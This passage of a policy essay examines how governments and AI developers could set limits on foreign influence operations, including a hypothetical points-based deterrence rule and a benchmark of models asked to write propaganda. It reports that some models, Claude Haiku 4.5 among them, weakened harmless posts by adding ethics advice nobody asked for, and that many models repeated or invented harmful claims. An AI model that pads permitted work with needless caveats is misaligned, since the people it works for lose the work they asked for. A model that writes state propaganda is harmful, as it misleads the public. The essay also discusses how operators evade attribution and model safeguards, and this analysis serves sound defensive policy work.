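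A protected period works against last-minute forgeries but not against slow campaigns. If the port government had protected the last six weeks before its September vote, the neighbour would have finished all six acts before the period began. A limit on effects covers both kinds of campaign, but it is almost impossible to prove that a campaign has broken it. Romania's judges annulled an election without estimating how many votes the campaign had changed.

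### What existing proposals would forbid

*From Blurred Lines to Red Lines*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (Faesen, Sweijs et al., 2020), treats limits on hybrid activity as norms, meaning shared expectations about how states should behave. A few governments promote a norm, others join once enough have accepted it, and eventually most take it for granted. The study examined five cases of Western responses to hybrid campaigns and found a norm emerging against cyber operations on electoral infrastructure, but none against disinformation.

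A companion case study, *Responding to Russian Disinformation in Peacetime* (2020), suggests a norm against covert election interference. It would forbid states from hacking, funding groups secretly or hiding the source of their messages. States could still try to influence foreign elections openly, through broadcasters such as Russia's RT or Britain's BBC, or by funding civic groups and declaring it. This is a compromise, since Russia would prefer a ban on all interference, which would also end foreign support for its opposition.

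Robert Knake, whom Faesen and colleagues cite, proposes that the United States ban its own intelligence agencies from covert election interference by executive order, as it has banned assassination. The United States would then recruit allies and open talks with Russia, offering a mutual promise that Russian leaders could present at home as a victory. The proposal is modeled on an American agreement with China against stealing trade secrets by hacking. But China had less reason to respect that agreement once relations soured and a tariff war began, so the norm depended on the wider relationship, as did the end of the AIDS story.

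Plummer (2025), in *Operating AI in the Gray Zone*, also starts with limits on American conduct, but sorts uses of AI into three groups:

- **Prohibited:** large-scale deception with deepfakes, synthetic personas or AI-amplified propaganda, interference in another state's democratic processes, and surveillance of civilians outside conflict zones.
- **Restricted:** predicting an adversary's wartime decisions, enforcing sanctions and automatically detecting disinformation campaigns, all with oversight and audits.
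- **Permitted:** early warning of threats, protecting critical infrastructure, and detecting foreign disinformation.

Plummer borrows this idea from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that politics, markets and other areas of life each have their own moral rules. A model that is acceptable for guiding missiles may be unacceptable for influencing voters. Plummer lists disinformation detection as both restricted and permitted, so an agency couldn't tell whether its detector needs an audit. He presents the groups as a starting framework and wants the National Security Council's staff to develop it. The prohibited group is the most useful for deterrence because it could also serve as a list of what the United States expects from others.

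### Can a state forbid what it does itself?

Democracies run covert influence operations too. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military used fake accounts in 2020 and 2021 to turn Filipinos against a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine. In December 2020 Facebook removed fake accounts aimed at the Central African Republic and Mali, and linked them to people associated with the French military.

A government can credibly threaten to punish others for something it does itself. Governments that spy on one another still expel each other's spies, and losing those officers hurts the government that sent them. Similarly, the port government could expel diplomats over the neighbour's fake accounts even if it ran fake accounts of its own.

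But its own operations would damage a norm more. The neighbour could expose them and ask third countries why they should punish only one side. The neighbour would also have less reason to hold back if it expected to face covert operations however it behaved.

A unilateral ban would address this only if other governments believed it would be followed. The United States has banned assassination since 1976, but it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020 and called it lawful self-defence. A ban on covert election interference would leave similar room for interpretation. It would not clearly cover the vaccine campaign in the Philippines, which concerned no election, or the port campaign, which targeted a vote in parliament. A broader ban, with an independent inspector who certified compliance every year, would be more convincing, although foreign governments still couldn't verify compliance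 themselves.

How a state responds to a breach can also weaken its red line. Faesen and colleagues argue that when the United States took the Internet Research Agency offline in 2018, it implied that a state may hack whatever it considers fake news. Russia or China could use the same reasoning against foreign newspapers and campaign groups. The researchers found that milder measures, such as public attribution and expulsions, carried less risk of such side effects.

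### Limits on what models can do

AI companies set another kind of limit by committing to act when one of their models becomes capable of serious harm. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company would then have to document why the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing the model.

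To measure manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) records people's attitudes, then randomly assigns them to one of three groups. One group uses no AI, one uses a model explicitly instructed to steer them, and one uses a model without that instruction. The researchers then measure attitudes again, along with behaviour. They distinguish how well manipulation works from how readily the model attempts it.

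Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly than other misuse and society can defend itself. Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers weapons such as biological and chemical ones, and models that might undermine human control, but not manipulation. A manipulation campaign that does a little damage each month could therefore fall below every level in the framework.

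Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company consider what rivals have released. If a public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. That is reasonable for one company, but it lets the least careful developer loosen the limit for others. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

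OpenAI once tracked persuasion as well. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the highest persuasion threshold in the company's first framework described content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework, which now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The last criterion tends to exclude the harm that salami tactics cause, because gradual influence is not instantaneous and its effects often fade.

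Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. thezvi accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but says this doesn't get OpenAI "off the hook". But OpenAI still restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and bans influence operations when it finds them. The fake Burke Institute case began when OpenAI investigated some AI-generated social media posts. The operators didn't need extraordinary powers of persuasion, so a capability threshold would not have stopped them.

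In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced another revision of the framework, after a security incident and signs that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. The planned changes cover monitoring, alignment and containment, and the announcement does not mention persuasion.

The European Union does treat manipulation as a risk that developers must assess. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists manipulation alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. These duties apply to the most powerful models, which the EU identifies mainly by how much computation was used to train them, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August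 2026. Meta refused to sign the code. OpenAI signed, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU even though its own framework doesn't track it.

### What models agree to write

A benchmark can test whether a model helps with propaganda, regardless of how persuasive the propaganda is. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) draws on a system that collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. The system picks out claims that would do serious harm if believed, and leaves out those that a fact-check has found true. Each week, the researchers ask 17 models to write social media content promoting 50 of these claims.

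The researchers phrase each request in four ways, from a plain instruction to one that gives the model the role of a news influencer or campaigner. No prompt mentions propaganda or the claim's source. The researchers then use another model to classify each response by whether it repeats the claim, exaggerates it or removes the harmful part. A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither repeat nor exaggerate the claim. In July 2026 the scores ranged from 9.3 to 91 percent.

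| Model | Repeated or exaggerated the claim | Exaggerated it | Wrote a harmless political post when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | Under 1% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | Under 1% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | 0% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64% | 2% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78% | 10% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 62% | 96% |

Model size did not explain the differences. Operators needed no special skill, since the models complied most often with the plain instruction. The Ministral models often made claims worse by inventing details. One added a line about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" that was not in the original claim.

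The last column comes from a control test with 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed many of these requests because it added unwanted advice about journalism ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the post. A low score for spreading propaganda can also reflect censorship. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 96 percent of the harmless posts but only 18 percent of the fact-based posts criticizing China, such as one about the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests.

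These results show that the benchmark would be hard to turn into a legal limit. If a regulator had required an integrity score of 80 percent, only the three Claude models would have passed, and each failed more than a quarter of the harmless requests. The test also uses only English, covers only four ways of asking, and measures whether a model will write a post, not whether the post would persuade anyone.

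### Why limits on models miss most campaigns

An operator needs only one model that complies, so an operator refused by Claude Haiku can turn to an open-weight Ministral or Gemma model. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemma, warns that releasing a model's weights may let people remove its safeguards, so InfoOps Bench scores may overstate how often downloaded models would refuse. The EU's strictest duties can apply to open-weight models, but only to very large ones, and Ministral 14B is small.

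Many of the requests in a campaign are also harmless on their own. In the port case, about one story in thirty on the fake newspaper is misleading. If it publishes thirty stories a day, a model that refuses every misleading one still writes the other 29, and the operator writes one by hand. A request to help a persona chat about school buses gives the model no sign that anything is wrong.

Thresholds for extraordinary persuasion miss such uses too, because a campaign can make up for weak messages by sending more of them. Rules about conduct suit influence operations better, because an AI company that sees one customer running forty personas can act on that pattern even if every message is harmless. If the operation uses an open-weight model, no AI provider can see the pattern, so defenders have to find it on the platforms where the messages appear.

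### A sample rule

A government could forbid a few acts outright and count lesser ones toward a threshold. In the following hypothetical rule for the port country, an independent commission decides whether a foreign state directed an act and publishes its findings. Ministers then have ten days to apply the listed response or explain to parliament why they won't.

Three acts bring an immediate response if the commission is at least 90 percent sure who was responsible:

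- impersonating an election official or giving voters false instructions;
- breaking into systems that register voters or count votes;
- threatening violence against a candidate, official or journalist.

The government expels two diplomats for any of these acts and asks its allies to do the same. Other acts earn points, which expire after twelve months.

| Act | Points |
|---|---|
| Running a network of ten or more covert personas | 2 |
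| Running a fake news outlet | 2 |
| Forging a recording or document of an official | 3 |
| Flooding an official process with fake submissions | 3 |
| Organised intimidation of a named person | 4 |
| Keeping an operation going sixty days after the commission exposes it | 2 |

An act gets full points if the commission is at least 90 percent sure which state is responsible, half points from 70 percent up to 90, and none below 70. The point total determines the response.

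| Total | Response |
|---|---|
| 3 | Publish the evidence and summon the ambassador |
| 6 | Expel two diplomats and ban the firms involved from working in the country |
| 10 | Freeze the assets of the people and firms responsible, and bar the neighbour's state-owned company from new port contracts for two years |

Like a cumulative-sum test, the rule takes earlier acts into account, but it counts only attributed acts, so a burst of genuine debate can't trigger it. The heaviest penalty falls on the company that the campaign was meant to help. Responses of these kinds have seldom ended a campaign, though few operators knew in advance what consequences another act would bring.

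### The port campaign under the rule

Suppose the commission investigates the six acts from the port case and reaches the following findings.

| Act | Finding | Confidence | Points | Total | New response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: forty personas | May | 75% | 1 | 1 | None |
| March: fake newspaper | May | 90% | 2 | 3 | Evidence published |
| April: messages to the journalist | June | 80% | 2 | 5 | None |
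| May: forged recording | June | 90% | 3 | 8 | Diplomats expelled and firms banned |
| June: fake comments | August | 60% | 0 | 8 | None |
| July: lorries held while the exposed newspaper blames the port law | August | 90% | 2 | 10 | Assets frozen and company barred |

The neighbour faces the heaviest response before the September vote, even though no single finding adds more than 3 points and none of its acts counts as forbidden. The messages to the journalist mention her daughter's school but don't threaten violence. Holding the lorries adds no points because customs officers did it openly. The last 2 points are for the newspaper, which was still running sixty days after its exposure.

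That gives the neighbour a clear reason to stop and a choice the Social Design Agency never had. If the neighbour had closed the newspaper in June, the total would have stayed at 8 and its company could still have bid for port contracts.

Uncertainty about who was responsible delays the response considerably. If every finding had been made with full confidence, the total would have reached 11 in June. The timetable is also optimistic, since a ten-month delay like the one after the 2016 American election would push the first finding to December.

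### How an attacker would adapt

The neighbour could slow down to 5 points every twelve months and collect 50 in a decade without losing a diplomat. A second limit of 12 points over three years would hold it to an average of less than 4 a year, but the commission's mistakes would also count for longer.

Hiding behind another contractor may work even better. If that cut the commission's confidence in the newspaper and recording findings from 90 to 80 percent, those findings would earn half points, the June total would be 5.5 instead of 8, and no diplomat would have to leave. The neighbour could also run five networks of nine personas, each too small to count unless the commission could prove that they shared an operator. AI makes it cheaper to split and vary accounts, but it does less to hide who pays for them.

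The list would make unlisted acts more attractive. The neighbour might pay real influencers instead of inventing them, or hold lorries for four weeks instead of four days. The government could add paid influencers to the list once it saw the change, but a longer list is harder to enforce and covers more ordinary political activity.

Under this rule, a neighbour with 10 points also faces no further penalty until some of them expire, so it might as well do everything it had been putting off. The government could fix this by extending the contract ban for every 3 further points.

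### What a false alarm would cost

The total of 10 depends on four judgements about who was responsible for the personas, the newspaper, the messages and the recording. If any one of them is removed, the total falls below 10. If the commission's confidence is accurate and its errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 49 percent. So when the government imposes its heaviest response, it is slightly more likely than not that at least one of the findings behind it is wrong.

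The chance that all four are wrong is about one in two thousand, so the count is much better evidence that the neighbour ran some campaign than that it deserves a particular penalty. But real errors are rarely independent. If the commission mistook one contractor's client for the neighbour, or was fooled by a third country imitating the neighbour, it could get several findings wrong at once.

The government could require the total to stay at 10 even after removing the largest finding. The port campaign would then never reach the top level, so the neighbour would escape the heaviest penalty for a campaign it really ran. But without this requirement, a mistake could make an innocent company lose two years of contracts, provoke the neighbour into holding more lorries, and show the neighbour that restraint doesn't protect it.

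### Should the limits be public?

Jake Thrupp, an adviser in the British Parliament, argues in Open Forum's *Red lines in the grey zone* that Western governments invite aggression by leaving their thresholds vague. His examples include Russian fighter jets that spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace and damage to undersea cables. Radar can show when a jet crosses Estonia's border, but governments haven't promised a specific response. Influence operations lack even a clear border, which makes clear thresholds harder to set but also more valuable.

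A published limit can look like permission to go almost as far, so its effect depends on what the neighbour was doing before. If the limit is 5 points a year, a neighbour that would otherwise reach 10 has to halve its campaign to comply. But one that had run only a fake newspaper, which counts for 2 points, may decide that it has room for more.

The government could publish the forbidden acts and the responses but keep secret the points total that triggers the heaviest response. Suppose the commission draws this limit at random each year from 9, 10, 11 and 12, and gives it to an auditor who publishes it afterwards. If the limit were known to be 10, a neighbour on 8 points could add a one-point act without triggering the heaviest response. With the secret draw, the same act has a one in four chance of triggering it. Giving the number to an auditor prevents ministers from choosing it after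 they see the neighbour's total.

Private warnings can be more specific than public ones, and they let the other side back down without losing face. In September 2016 President Obama told Vladimir Putin in person to stop interfering in the American election. On 31 October his administration sent another warning through a hotline the two countries used for cyber incidents. American officials had worried most about tampering with the vote count, and they reported none. The warnings may have deterred it, but nobody knows whether Russia had planned any. The Internet Research Agency kept posting, and WikiLeaks went on publishing stolen emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman.

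Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. Either government could use the channel to say which acts it would treat as serious, or to ask whether the other had authorised a forged video before responding to it. The channel would help most with sudden incidents. A fake newspaper that runs one misleading story in thirty is unlikely to prompt an urgent call. Allies and voters also would not hear a warning given only through the channel, so they could not hold the government to it.

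### Protecting lawful speech

Residents who agree with the foreign state are most at risk of being mistaken for participants in its campaign. A dockworker who opposes the port law may repeat the fake newspaper's claim about nine thousand jobs word for word because he read it and believed it. If the commission treats him as a participant, it punishes him for an opinion.

Rules against foreign influence have often reached too far. In 2024 Georgia passed a law that required organisations with more than 20 percent foreign funding to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power", a label that covered independent media and human rights groups. France's 2018 law against election disinformation is narrower. Faesen and colleagues explain that it covers false information that is manifest, spread deliberately on a massive scale, and likely to disturb the peace or affect the result. Even so,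 Twitter cited the law in 2019 when it refused a French government advertisement encouraging people to vote, though it later reversed its decision.

Politicians can also abuse the power to decide which media are legitimate. In 2017, Emmanuel Macron's campaign refused to accredit RT because the outlet spread false stories. Faesen and colleagues consider the campaign's methods effective but warn that other leaders could label honest journalists illegitimate in the same way.

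The sample rule would be safer if it depended on concealed state direction and never on a post's content. It could then assign points for a true claim from a persona run by the neighbour's intelligence service, but not for a citizen's false claim. Anonymous accounts would stay lawful, and the commission would have to prove the link to a state instead of asking users to disprove it. The commission should publish its findings about the state without naming private residents, and anyone it does name should have a quick appeal to a court.

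Those protections would slow the commission down and let some operations continue. They matter because the port government wants its law to pass, and the residents whose posts look most like the neighbour's propaganda will often be the government's critics.
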